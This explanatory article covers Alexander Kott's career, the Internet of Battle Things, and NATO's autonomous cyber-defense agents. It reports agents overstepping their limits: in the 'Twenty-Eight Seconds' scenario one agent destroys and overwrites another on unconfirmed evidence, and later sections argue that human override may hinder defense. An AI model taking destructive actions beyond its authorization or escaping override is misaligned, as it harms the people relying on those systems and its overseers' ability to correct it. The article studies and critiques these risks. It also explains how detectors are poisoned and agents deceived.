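# Alexander Kott on the Internet of Battle Things and autonomous cyber-defense agents

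## Kott's career and his picture of a battlefield of networked machines

Alexander Kott is an engineer and artificial intelligence researcher who served for several years as chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, the Army's organization for basic research. He studies ground combat between forces that rely on many networked, partly autonomous machines, and how to defend the computers inside those machines. The Internet of Battle Things (IoBT) is his name for the sensors, weapons, vehicles, robots and worn devices that he expects to communicate and act together on a battlefield. He and a NATO research group also proposed that software agents should defend military computers, mostly without human help. An agent is software that perceives its surroundings and plans and takes actions to reach its goals.

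### Career

Kott earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Pittsburgh in 1989 with research on AI methods for inventing complex systems, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army selects senior research scientist for cyber resiliency* (2020). SCORE's *Alexander Kott*, a profile he wrote for a network of business mentors, lists the manufacturer AlliedSignal and the Pittsburgh software company Carnegie Group among his employers. At Carnegie Group he directed research and development, and he applied AI to engineering design and to planning in factories, telecommunications and aviation, according to AIAA's *Alexander Kott*, a conference biography.

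From 2003 to 2008 he was a program manager at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays companies and universities to do high-risk military research. He controlled annual budgets of up to $30 million and oversaw more than 100 scientists and engineers from over 20 organizations. From 2009 to 2016 he ran the Army laboratory's Network Science Division, with more than 140 staff. According to the author note in his *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), a study that checked old predictions against events, he had earlier held one directorship at the Army's night-vision research center and another at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

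Kott became the laboratory's chief scientist in 2017. In March 2020 he took on a second title, senior research scientist for cyber resiliency, one of fewer than 50 Army science posts that rank with generals. Cyber resiliency is a system's ability to keep working and recover after an attacker gets in. Kott said at the time that the science behind it was still in its infancy.

Scott Schoenfeld took over as chief scientist in 2023, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *DEVCOM ARL Chief Scientist celebrates 30 years of service on retirement* (2025). By August 2024, Kott was calling himself a science and technology consultant in the author note to Kott, Dubynskyi, Paziuk and colleagues' *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* (2024). On April 28, 2026, he opened a speaker series at the Army's Mad Scientist Laboratory, a program on future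 war, with a talk on preparing for "black swan" technologies, disruptive ones that planners fail to foresee. Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026) introduced him as the former chief scientist and gave no current post.

### Books on opponents, commanders and networks

Much of Kott's later writing about machines grew out of his work on how people try to outthink one another. In 2006 he and William McEneaney edited *Adversarial Reasoning*, a collection of computational methods for inferring an opponent's intentions and predicting their actions. The methods account for deception, because an opponent who expects to be watched will stage some of what the watcher sees. *Information Warfare and Organizational Decision-Making*, a companion volume Kott edited the same year, covers the damage that false or badly timed information does inside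 a command staff.

His DARPA work on commanders led to *Battle of Cognition* in 2008. The program behind it, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control, ran from 2004 to 2007, when the Army was considering light, fast vehicles that would give up armor and rely on information to see the enemy from far away and strike first. *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) describes the worry that prompted the experiments, which was that soldiers might be unable to absorb, understand and act on everything the drones and ground sensors sent them. The Army would then have given up armor without getting the protection that information was supposed to provide.

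*Cyber Defense and Situational Awareness*, which Kott edited with Cliff Wang and Robert Erbacher in 2014, applied the same question to computer networks. Cyber situational awareness is knowing what is happening on a network, what it means and what is likely to come next. Defenders cannot see malware, the hostile software that an attacker places on a computer, the way a commander can see a hill. They have to infer its presence from the traces it leaves.

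### The battlefield of 2050

In March 2015 about thirty technologists, officers and futurists met for two days near the University of Maryland to imagine a ground battle 35 years ahead. Kott, Alberts and colleagues published the organizers' report as *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (2015). The organizers asked participants to picture falling asleep in 2015 and waking in the middle of the fighting. As a comparison, they described a soldier who slept from 1881 to 1916. He would wake to machine guns, long-range artillery, field telephones and aircraft, but would still recognize about half of what he saw.

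The imagined battlefield measured roughly 100 by 100 kilometers and included a populated center. Participants chose the developments that mattered most, gave reasons to expect each one, and worked out how an enemy would respond. One of the two discussion groups, which dealt with seeing, communicating and deciding, chose seven developments.

| Development | What participants expected | How an enemy might respond |
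|---|---|---|
| Augmented humans | A few soldiers with implants and sharper senses | Swamp them with ordinary soldiers or machines; hack the implants |
| Automated decisions | Software that checks facts, directs sensors and reroutes messages | Feed it false inputs; overload it |
| Misinformation as a weapon | Small, well-placed falsehoods that delay or distort decisions | Authenticate sources and cross-check them |
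| Micro-targeting | Weapons or other measures aimed at one identified person | Use decoys; shift authority to other people |
| Large-scale self-organization | People and agents that form and re-form teams by themselves | Plant "moles" that destroy trust inside the team |
| Cognitive modeling of the opponent | Models of a particular commander's biases and habits | Build a misleading public profile |
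| Coping with imperfect information | Soldiers and tools that judge how far to trust a report | Run better misinformation campaigns |

The other group described a battlefield where robots would greatly outnumber human fighters and range from insect-sized sensors to vehicles that carry a whole team. Many would have no body and would exist only as programs on the battlefield's computers. The group on seeing, communicating and deciding expected the pace of fighting to move people, in many cases, from being "in the loop", where a process waits for a human decision, to being "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in only beforehand or afterwards.

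In *War of 2050*, Kott, Alberts and Wang (2015) concluded from the same two days that intelligent machines, augmented soldiers, the fight over information and looser forms of command all depend on computers and communications, so the side that protects those will be able to use the rest. They also expected humans to keep control of weapons, provided combatants honored a ban on autonomous ones.

The workshop is weak evidence about 2050. Its participants were invited, assigned no probabilities, and treated force fields the same way as better sensors. The organizers excluded budgets and policy from the discussion, although these often decide which technologies an army buys. The workshop was better at tracing countermeasures, because participants had to argue from the enemy's side as well as their own.

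*War of 2050* describes a battlefield with so many sensors that forces can hardly hide. Kott's emphasis had shifted by March 2020, when he said in *Intelligent Battlefield of the Future with Dr. Alexander Kott*, an episode of the Army podcast The Convergence, that complexity can help a force hide. The two views are compatible if more sensors produce both more sightings and more clutter, in which case the outcome depends on which side sorts the clutter faster.

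Kott wrote about 2050 again in two laboratory reports of 2018, *Potential science and technology game changers for the ground warfare of 2050* in February and *Ground warfare in 2050*, subtitled "how it might look", in August. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018) sorts the "intelligent things" of 2035 to 2050, which include cyber-defense agents, into a small number of types. One is an off-road robot that moves soldiers, supplies and munitions. Kott thought armies would have to adopt it because lethal weapons would force units to spread out, and those units would still need supplies. At the time, such vehicles mostly moved slowly under remote control, drove themselves on orderly roads or followed a leader on rough ones.

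### The Internet of Battle Things

The laboratory held a planning meeting on November 9 and 10, 2015 to turn this sort of picture into a research agenda. Kott, Swami and West published the result as *The Internet of Battle Things* (2016) in the magazine *Computer*. They started from the civilian Internet of Things, which consists of networked household and industrial devices. Such devices are more useful when they are smarter and can communicate with one another, and they thought the same would be true of military equipment. They expected such networks to dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years if armies could run them, get useful information out of them, and keep them trustworthy under enemy attack.

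Running the network is hard because of its size and because the army would own only part of it. A brigade fighting in a very large city might borrow the phones, cameras and sensors already there. Participants in the November meeting suggested a million things per square kilometer, or one per square meter, as a reasonable target for study. Across the whole area of the 2015 workshop's battlefield, that density would mean ten billion devices, though nobody proposed it for areas outside a city. The number is a conjecture about what to prepare for and was not derived from a count. Later texts stated it a little more firmly. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, called it "not an unreasonable expectation", reasoning that one apartment building can hold thousands of devices, and a 2019 version of the same text has "millions".

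No soldier could configure such a network by hand. Manufacturers follow different standards, and borrowed devices come with no reliable description of how they behave, so the network would have to discover them, identify their characteristics and keep that information current during the operation. Software would also determine which devices communicate, about what, and for how long. Distance makes this harder for an army than for a city. Kott and his co-authors expected civilian data to travel a few meters by radio before reaching fiber, and military data to travel at least a few kilometers. They wanted the network to retain a "get me home" capability, a reduced level of service that lets the unit carry on even if the network collapses or the enemy corrupts it.

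Size also has advantages. With enough sensors in an area, losing any one of them doesn't matter. A force can also disconnect any device it suspects and use another, which the article calls "disposable" security. Ukraine provided a real example six years later, after Russian hackers disabled the Viasat satellite modems that its government relied on. According to Kott, Dubynskyi and colleagues, Ukrainian officials discarded the system instead of repairing it, and replacement Starlink terminals began to arrive within four days. The example supports the idea for equipment that someone else can deliver quickly in bulk. It is weaker evidence that the approach would work for a unit under fire that has only the devices around it, or for a device whose corruption nobody has noticed.

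#### Human attention as the tightest limit

Kott, Swami and West argued that the tightest limit would be "human cognition bandwidth", the amount of information a person can process, rather than the channel bandwidth engineers usually worry about. Engineers can add radio channels and processors, but they can do little to increase the attention of a tired soldier under fire, who needs a short warning relevant to the mission, not a million sensor readings. Surplus information can also do harm by leading people to act in ways that turn out worse than if they had acted without it.

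The November participants guessed that the network would have to reduce its data by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> (the article prints "10E15") before passing it on. At that ratio, a petabyte, which would fill a thousand one-terabyte disks, shrinks to a single byte, about one typed letter. No compression method can preserve content at that ratio, so the network would have to discard nearly all of its data, and the hard part is choosing what to keep.

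Kott and his co-authors proposed layers of software brokers, or "concierges", to select the information each person or machine receives. Each sensor would filter its own data before sending it. Brokers above it would combine reports from many sensors, interpret them and deliver a digest to whoever or whatever needs it. A broker could use the mission's plan and rehearsals, which show who will need what, to determine which information is useful, and then learn from experience once events depart from the plan. However, the original data become harder to find, so a soldier who doubts the digest may be unable to check it.

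They argued this but gave no measurements. Kott was more careful in his 2018 paper, where he wrote that attention "may become" the most severe constraint. The DARPA experiments had at least studied the question with real commanders, though with far fewer sensors than a million per square kilometer.

#### Teaching a system a false "normal"

The enemy in the article attacks the network physically, jams its radio links, cuts its power and plants malware on its devices. Kott and his co-authors ranked attacks on human judgment as perhaps the most important. A soldier who suspects that the enemy controls part of the network will use it less, even if the suspicion is wrong.

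An obvious defense is anomaly detection, in which software learns what ordinary activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. It might track how much electricity each device draws, for instance, because altered hardware or software can change the pattern. A patient opponent can exploit this learning. If trucks drive past a group of sensors every night for a month and nothing follows, the system learns to treat night convoys as harmless. When the trucks carry assault troops the next night, no alarm sounds because the convoy looks normal. More training data would make the error worse, since the enemy is producing the data. Kott and his co-authors concluded that effective deception can defeat any measure of normality.

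Kott and his co-authors saw the most hope in the variety of the network, because a deception is harder to keep consistent as the number and kinds of sensors grow. The trucks in the example would have to look right on camera, sound right through microphones and shake the ground by the right amount. Defenders can also deceive attackers, by planting false information in some of their own devices or by building decoy computers, known as honeypots, to attract intruders. Kott and his co-authors did not say how many independent sources it takes to expose a careful deception. To find out, they called for new work in game theory on games with a vast number of possible moves, in which each player sees only a small part of the game.

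### The research alliance

In October 2017 the Army laboratory granted $25 million for work on this agenda through the Internet of Battlefield Things Collaborative Research Alliance. The grant covered the first five years of a possible ten-year program led by the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The partners were Carnegie Mellon, Georgetown, the University of Massachusetts, the University of Southern California, the Berkeley and Los Angeles campuses of the University of California, and the research institute SRI International.

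The alliance's researchers took up the problems of the 2016 article in more technical detail. Some worked on quickly assembling a usable network out of military, civilian and even hostile devices, and others on "reflexes" that let a network adapt without waiting for orders. Other groups studied security against tampering, dependability when parts fail, and services such as prediction and anomaly detection. A separate effort built the means to test the resulting theories in military scenarios. The University of Illinois, on the alliance's website, credits Kott with inventing the term "Internet of Battlefield Things" and reports his view, from a *Wall Street Journal* interview, that the idea had revolutionized the laboratory's research. Kott was a chief scientist judging his own concept, but the laboratory did fund work on it through the grant.

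### What AI lacked in 2018, and where it stands

Kott did not think the AI of 2018 could run such a battlefield. In *Challenges and Characteristics*, he wrote that machine learning needed major advances before it would matter in real combat, and he identified specific gaps.

Learning from few and misleading examples came near the top. Image recognition had advanced with ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures, but on a battlefield both sides keep changing their tactics, so a system sees each new situation only a few times, mostly without labels. A typical example might be a short video clip showing mostly rubble. Some examples mislead by accident, as when a bad action happens to succeed, and the enemy will have staged others. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, pointed to two lines of research that might help. In domain adaptation, a model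 trained on plentiful data from calm settings adjusts to a new place after seeing a few examples. In meta-learning, a system learns how to learn, so it can pick up a new task in very few steps, perhaps only one.

Learning from few examples has improved a lot by 2026, and large pretrained models routinely take up a new task from a handful of examples or a written description. Deliberate deception remains an unsolved problem, as attackers can still mislead capable models with doctored images or planted text.

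Electric power was another gap. The most successful AI ran on large computers in distant buildings, whereas battlefield AI has to fit inside small sensors, tiny robots and handheld radios. Sending the work to a remote data center fails when the enemy jams the link. Kott's view differed from that of the 2015 workshop, whose participants expected neither energy supply nor computing power to limit the machines of 2050. They were looking 35 years ahead, while Kott was describing the hardware of his day, so both may prove right. Compact models now run on phones and laptops without a connection, but the strongest ones still need data centers, so a jammed unit would have to use a weaker model.

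Kott's last complaint was that question-answering software could not sustain a dialogue in which soldiers and machines build a shared understanding of a changing scene that the enemy is trying to distort. The software worked well on large, stable and fairly accurate bodies of text such as encyclopedias. He suggested training people and agents together in realistic simulations, with virtual civilians and enemies far more lifelike than those in video games.

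People now routinely hold fluent conversations with machines, and the Army has begun to use this capability for planning. Soldier Systems' *Army Data Researchers Reshape Soldier-AI Collaboration to Strengthen, Accelerate Battlefield Planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental assistant from Kott's old laboratory that was part of a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Its developers hope to cut planning time from hours or days to seconds. Planning is an easier test than the one Kott set, in which a soldier and a robot must talk to each other during a fight while the enemy feeds both of them false reports.

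## Why Kott wants software agents to defend military computers, and how they would work

Every vehicle, sensor and weapon in Kott's Internet of Battle Things contains computers that an enemy can attack. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, he described the agent that defends those computers as exceptionally important because the other intelligent machines could not survive without it.

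Kott developed the idea as chairman of IST-152, a NATO research group on autonomous agents for cyber defense. Scientists from 11 countries took part from September 2016 to September 2019 (Théron and Kott, 2019, *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*). The group called its proposed defender an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). An AICA runs on a system, fights malware there and helps the system recover, usually without human involvement.

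### The argument for an agent that acts alone

Kott and his co-authors assumed that some malware will get in, however good the barriers are. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) cited a 2018 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that nearly all the major weapons programs tested between 2012 and 2017 had weaknesses an enemy could use to disrupt their missions. The auditors did not count enemy break-ins, but such widespread weaknesses are a good reason to plan for break-ins.

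Many organizations defend their networks from a central post. Sensors on each computer send data to the post, where analysts and powerful software look for malware and repair the computer remotely. On a battlefield, the enemy may jam the radio links, or a unit may keep radio silence to avoid being located. Kott (2023) pointed out in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* that malware can also cut or falsify these communications.

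Military computers in the field are unlikely to have anyone nearby who can defend them. A vehicle's crew lacks the skill and time to hunt malware during a fight, and an unmanned vehicle has no crew. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) argued in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* that the number of devices is growing faster than the number of experts. They cited a forecast that the world's connected devices would grow from 15 billion in 2015 to 200 billion in 2020. The forecast was far too high, but the argument only requires devices to greatly outnumber specialists.

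The last premise, which Théron, Kott and colleagues (2018) set out in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, is that the response to an attack has to run at machine speed because people take too long to decide on complex problems. Théron and Kott also expected malware that would find its own targets and devise its own attacks without waiting for human direction.

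Attackers can now automate much of this. In *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the AI security company Irregular concluded from a report by the AI developer Anthropic that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team. But inside a jammed vehicle, both the malware and the agent fighting it would be limited to what the vehicle's own processors can run.

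From these premises Kott and his co-authors concluded that an agent on the vehicle has to detect the malware, choose a response and carry it out by itself. A shortage of experts alone would not require autonomy, since one remote center can protect many vehicles while the links work. But remote help is impossible when the link is broken or the attack finishes before anyone can respond. The NATO group chose to study a single vehicle, ship or drone with poor communications and at least one computer that malware has infected or may have infected. Both problems are likely in that case, so the argument for autonomy is strong.

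It is less clear how intelligent the local defender has to be. A simple program could restore a clean copy of the software or switch off an infected radio according to fixed rules. Kott acknowledged in 2023 that an agent short of time may have to fall back on quick "condition-action" rules, so the need for speed favors the simplest kind of agent. The case for planning and learning depends on the claims that capable malware will adapt to fixed rules and that a crude response can do serious damage, for example by shutting down a computer the crew needs in order to fight. Both claims are plausible, but the NATO group supported them with scenarios and did not compare a planning agent with a simple one.

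Two members of the group, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar, questioned whether agents would justify the extra training, new procedures and certification on some systems. These included systems that need stable links to make decisions quickly but operate over unreliable ones, and systems that must decide accurately under all conditions. Thomas and Drašar added that an advanced agent needs hardware with space, power and cooling, which are limited in a vehicle. Their comments appear in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a workshop in Prague.

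Theron and colleagues reserved agents for weapons, communications, the automated systems that run a ship or vehicle, and command systems in combat. They left office systems and peacetime command systems to conventional monitoring centers.

### Doers and watchers

In *Doers, Not Watchers*, Kott and Theron (2020) complained that most cyber-defense tools do little more than monitor traffic, recognize suspicious patterns and issue alerts. Kott later conceded that such tools also take limited action by blocking connections and quarantining files, but he thought they still lacked a response in several steps, followed by recovery. An antivirus program might remove one infected file, but an AICA would also have to work out where else the malware had spread, decide which connections to cut, reinstall damaged software and check that the vehicle still worked.

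Commercial security products that run on individual computers were moving in this direction in 2018. Kott expected their makers to keep relying on a central server or the cloud, and therefore to limit what the software on each computer could do alone.

In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between automated systems, machines found and repaired software flaws without human help. Kott and colleagues gave the AICA the different job of finding and defeating malware that has already used such a flaw. The two jobs complement each other, because an agent that removes malware without repairing the flaw may soon face it again.

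### The five functions

The NATO group's main product was a reference architecture, a general plan of a system's parts and how they connect that different builders can follow. The group hoped this would let agents from different NATO countries work together. It adapted a standard model from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, in which a program perceives its surroundings, updates its picture of them, and chooses an action.

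| Function | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and identifying the state of the world | Logs, network traffic, file checks, data on the agent's own health, messages | A description of the situation, including signs of infection |
| Planning and choosing actions | That description, a list of possible actions, the agent's goals | A plan ready to carry out |
| Collaborating | Requests and replies from other agents, the command node or a person | Warnings, requests for help, an agreed plan |
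| Executing | The plan and the system's technical configuration | Commands, and reports on their results |
| Learning | Records of actions, observations and results | Updated knowledge for the other functions |

The command node is the central post, human or automated, that directs the agents when communications allow. The group left open whether one program would perform all five functions or several specialized programs would share them. If several shared them, the enemy could break the whole chain of functions by disabling one program.

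#### Sensing

Drašar and three colleagues illustrated sensing with a vehicle that picks up malware from a mechanic's computer. In their example, the agent misses two of the three successful infections. It notices nothing when the malware enters the vehicle's control system. Later the malware contacts the battle management system, which handles orders and positions. The agent detects an unusual connection and marks both systems as suspect, and it becomes more confident when a check finds altered software. When the malware then attacks the communications system, the agent records the attempt but does not detect that it succeeded. The agent rates the control system as almost certainly infected only when the vehicle starts to respond abnormally.

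To recognize unusual behavior, the agent needs a baseline of normal behavior. Drašar and his colleagues thought it could get one because most Army systems have precisely defined operating limits. Normal behavior is easier to learn in a single vehicle than in a city full of borrowed devices, where the enemy can manipulate the data. But the agent still depends on the host computer's operating system for much of what it observes, and malware that controls the operating system can intercept the agent's requests.

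#### Planning

Benoît LeBlanc and Krzysztof Rzadca based planning on two functions. The first, *f*<sub>a</sub>(*s*), gives the actions available in state *s*. The second, *f*<sub>w</sub>(*s*, *a*), gives the states that could result after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with their probabilities where possible.

Suppose the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed, and the agent detects a radio transmission it has never seen before. *f*<sub>a</sub> might return three possible actions: do nothing, shut down the radio, or shut down the entire computer system. *f*<sub>w</sub> might predict that shutting down the radio will cause a weapon to malfunction. The agent applies both functions again to each predicted state, which produces a tree of possible futures.

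The tree grows quickly. With ten possible actions at each step and three possible results of each action, five steps produce 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million, paths. LeBlanc and Rzadca accepted that the agent would probably have to prune the tree, which may discard the best plan. The agent will also choose badly if *f*<sub>w</sub> is wrong, for instance if the model leaves out the link between the radio and the weapon.

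A separate component compares the predicted states with the agent's goals and selects a plan. In an emergency, it takes one of the first plans it receives. If the vehicle is parked at base and the attack is familiar, identifying the attacker may matter most, so the agent plants a fake password file to see whether anyone opens it. In combat, the agent might restore the altered file from a backup. Before passing on the plan, the component removes steps that do not fit the situation and adds any necessary preparation.

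#### Collaborating

An agent seeks help when it cannot identify the situation or find a suitable plan by itself. Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini described how two agents would find each other, verify each other's identity, and exchange lists of the services and computing capacity they offer. Each could then accept, reject or amend the other's proposals.

In one of Dushku and Mancini's examples, agent A finds that a service is malicious and warns agent B, which runs the same service. B may stop the service immediately, finish its current plan first, agree to stop only if A takes over one of its tasks, or ignore the warning. The exchange fails if jamming blocks the messages. It can also go wrong if the enemy controls one of the agents, so they wanted agents to share only what the joint task requires. They left the details of negotiation to future work.

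#### Executing

The executing component runs commands with an administrator's privileges, so it can do damage as well as repair it. Fabio De Gaspari, Mancini and Agostino Panico wanted it to use only "atomic" actions, which either finish completely or change nothing, so that an interruption cannot leave a repair half done.

The component checks whether each command ran and, separately, whether the system changed as intended. Both checks are necessary because the agent may delete a file while the malware keeps running in memory. If either check fails, the component adjusts the action or requests a new plan. The group had not yet worked out how an agent would revise a plan halfway through, although an opponent's reactions will often make this necessary.

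#### Learning

Kott and Alessandro Guarino divided an agent's experience into episodes. They wrote an episode as *E* = ({*a*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>}, *V*), where each *a*<sub>i</sub> is an action, *e*<sub>i</sub> is what the agent observes after it, and *V* is a score for the resulting situation.

The agent can use its past episodes to plan. Suppose it has just taken actions 13 and 76 and needs a result that scores at least 0.75. It finds an earlier episode in which it took actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 and ended with a score of 0.83, so it now takes actions 6 and 52. It could also train a neural network on its episodes to predict the score of each possible next action, then take the action with the highest predicted score.

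Kott and Guarino presented these as simplified sketches. They did not explain what the agent should do when no past episode matches well, and the same actions may have a different effect on another day. Scoring is also difficult. The simplest method they considered adds up experts' ratings of how strongly each observation points to enemy activity, and they called it "not really workable". One problem is that hidden malware would produce a good score. Small computers may be unable to support learning during a mission, so Kott and Guarino also allowed for agents that only record what happens or rely entirely on knowledge loaded beforehand.

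### Twenty-eight seconds

De Lucia and colleagues wrote a scenario that shows these functions in a fight, and the NATO group reprinted it as "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA". In it, the agent Blue-17 protects one device, such as an Android phone. Blue-19 and Blue-23 protect neighboring devices, and Red-35 is enemy malware. The times are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

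| Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 enters Blue-17's device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 contacts the command node |
| 3 | With no answer from the node, Blue-17 contacts Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both receive the message |
| 10 | Blue-17 has received no reply and stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
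| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid digital signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

Blue-17 takes 11.8 seconds to move from suspicion to action and spends almost ten of them waiting for others. It waits because its diagnosis is uncertain and it needs confirmation before doing anything destructive. For the same reason, it first isolates Red-35 in a honeypot, where it can observe the malware. Red-35 can do damage during the delay, but with a shorter wait the agent would act on weaker evidence.

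The end of the scenario is harder to justify. A valid digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Blue-23's signature may have failed because the enemy controls Blue-23, but jamming could also have garbled the message, or the enemy could have forged it from another device. De Lucia and his co-authors first say that Blue-23 "may be compromised" and then treat this as fact, though Blue-17 gathers no further evidence. Blue-17 could therefore destroy a healthy agent on another device, where the NATO design otherwise forbids destructive actions.

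If the enemy does control Blue-23, replacing the agent may not be enough, because the scenario includes no step to clean the rest of the device. The command node also keeps changing its network address, using a formula that every agent has. An enemy who had captured Blue-23 might extract the formula and use it to find the node.

De Lucia and colleagues derived requirements for the agent from the scenario. It should run on the device it protects but outside that device's operating system, because malware can disable or deceive security software inside it. A sensor elsewhere on the network would be safer from the malware but could not inspect the device's files. Detection also has to be fast, use little computing power and produce few false alarms, since a false alarm can block a message that the mission depends on. If an agent checked 100,000 legitimate connections a day on a single device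 and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, it would still interrupt ten a day.

### The 2023 volume and civilian systems

Kott edited *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (Springer, 2023), a 21-chapter guide to the field. Its chapters cover how agents perceive threats, plan responses, learn about an opponent and work with people, as well as testing, risk, command and policy. One chapter is devoted to recovery, and three case studies describe systems that people have built. Some chapters take up work that the NATO group left unfinished. For example, *Collaboration and Negotiation* (Chatterjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that agents could use to cooperate and negotiate.

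The volume also covers uses beyond the battlefield, in electricity grids, space communications and large computing centers. In his opening chapter, Kott argues that autonomous defenders must replace human-based defense across society as the number of automated systems grows. His main civilian example is the self-driving car. A criminal who takes control of a car at high speed could kill its passengers before a remote team begins to respond.

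Speed matters as much in that example as in a military vehicle, but the other premises are weaker. A car usually has a working connection that no army is jamming, and its manufacturer can employ experts to watch over a whole fleet. A car can also pull over and stop, unless the malware controls the brakes, while a military vehicle under fire may have to keep moving. These differences favor using a local agent for emergencies over replacing human defenders. *The Path to Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2025), an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposes the more modest aim of agents that help human defenders by automating critical steps in their work.

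Kott came close to this view in his own chapter when he discussed remote centers. He granted that a competent center would have broader abilities than an agent, and that people would have to step in when malware defeats the agent. The agent would take over when the link fails or the center cannot respond in time. He wanted a clear procedure for handing control between them, and another for periods when both are active, since an agent might cut a connection that the center needs for its repairs.

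## What the agents could damage, and how far people could control them

An agent that can delete software, stop services and cut connections can also do so by mistake. At their 2017 workshop in Prague, Kott and colleagues asked how to ensure that an agent takes no undesirable destructive actions. Kott conceded in 2023 that nobody can guarantee this. An agent may "break" the computer it defends, disable important software, or corrupt or delete data. Careful design reduces the risk, but making such a complex program reliable is difficult and expensive.

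Kott says users must weigh this risk against what they might lose if the agent does nothing. He gives no formula, but the comparison can be written as one. Let *p* be the probability that malware is present and *L* the loss it would cause. Let *q* be the probability that the response does damage and *D* the loss from that damage. The average loss is *pL* from waiting and *qD* from acting, so the agent should act when *pL* is larger. The numbers below are invented.

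| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware 80% likely, would cost 100; response has a 20% chance of damage costing 60 | 80 | 12 | Act |
| Same, but malware only 10% likely | 10 | 12 | Wait |
| Malware 80% likely, but would cost only 10 | 8 | 12 | Wait |
| Malware 80% likely, would cost 100; damage from the response would cost 500 | 80 | 100 | Wait |

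With the costs in the first row, acting is worthwhile if malware is more than 12% likely, assuming the response always stops it. If the response worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 24%.

A real agent would have to estimate all these numbers, and the enemy can influence the estimates. An attacker who knows roughly how the agent decides could plant harmless traces that look like malware, which would raise the agent's estimate of *p* and lead the agent to do the damage itself.

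The balance also depends on where the agent works. In 2018, Kott weighed the risk against the death or destruction that an enemy would cause if the agent did not act. When the possible loss is that large, almost any response is worth trying. In civilian use, malware will often do less harm, and a mistaken response can be very expensive. In *Cyber Autonomy* (2020), Ko supports automated defense but points out that operators cannot abruptly shut down the software that runs a nuclear power plant. Kott called his own weighing of risks "not fully comforting" and looked for other ways to manage the danger.

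### Human intervention during an attack

Kott, Alexandre Ligo and Igor Linkov argued that having a person watch the agent, with the power to overrule it, may make matters worse. Kott compared the agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The passenger can grab the wheel or let the car steer itself, and the right choice depends on which of them is more likely to avoid the collision. Kott thought it would usually be the car, because a passenger who rarely drives anymore is less alert and less practiced. He expected people to do even worse in cyber defense, because engineers designed cars for human drivers, while events inside a computer are too numerous and too brief for a person to follow.

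The analogy fits decisions that take seconds, but many intrusions are much slower. Ko notes that skilled intruders often hide in a network for months or years before they strike, so an agent that discovers one may have time to ask for help. Malware writers may also study how the agent reacts and exploit it, whereas a pedestrian isn't trying to cause a crash. Kott offered no measurements of people and agents handling the same attack, so his view of who would do better is a prediction.

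Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, started from the same comparison but reached a different conclusion. A self-driving car has an "operational design domain", the conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which it may drive itself. Kang and colleagues proposed an equivalent for agents in security operations centers, where staff defend an organization's networks. It defines which computers an agent may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. In their example, the agent may isolate a computer that is not part of live operations without approval, but two people must approve before it isolates a service that customers use.

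They also listed ways cyber defense differs from driving. Damage can spread through systems that many organizations share, whereas a car crash happens in one place. The agent depends on software from a long chain of suppliers, any of whom may introduce a fault. An enemy may attack the logs and safeguards that people rely on to control the agent.

Kang and colleagues would authorize an automatic action only if people can limit it, interrupt it, recover from it and reconstruct it from records. To measure whether people can interrupt it, they defined an intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. An organization would estimate this from its staff's past response times, whether the override channel works and who is on call.

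Inside a jammed vehicle, that probability is close to zero, so an AICA would fail the test in the conditions where Kott wants to use it. A commander might still accept the risk in combat, and Kang and colleagues were writing about centers with staff on duty. But Kott's argument gives a civilian operator with a working link little reason to give up the power to interrupt the agent.

### Control before and after the fight

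Kott wanted people to control the agent mainly by shaping it in advance. Designers choose its goals, decision criteria and initial knowledge. If it learns from data, they select the examples. They then test its behavior on a range of cases and write rules that limit what it may do. Once the agent is in service, supervisors can watch its behavior and change its goals, limits or training examples without switching it off. They make these changes deliberately, between fights, rather than taking control during one.

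This approach suits the speed of an attack, but it relies on people to foresee the situations the agent will meet. Kang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how people might fail to do so. An agent detects a large number of files changing names on an important server, which is typical of ransomware, malware that locks files until the owner pays. It cuts the server off from the network, which interrupts a service for customers. But staff were moving the files as part of an approved project, which nobody had entered in the agent's list of exceptions. Mistakes of this kind are easy to make, though in this case a person with an override could repair the damage quickly.

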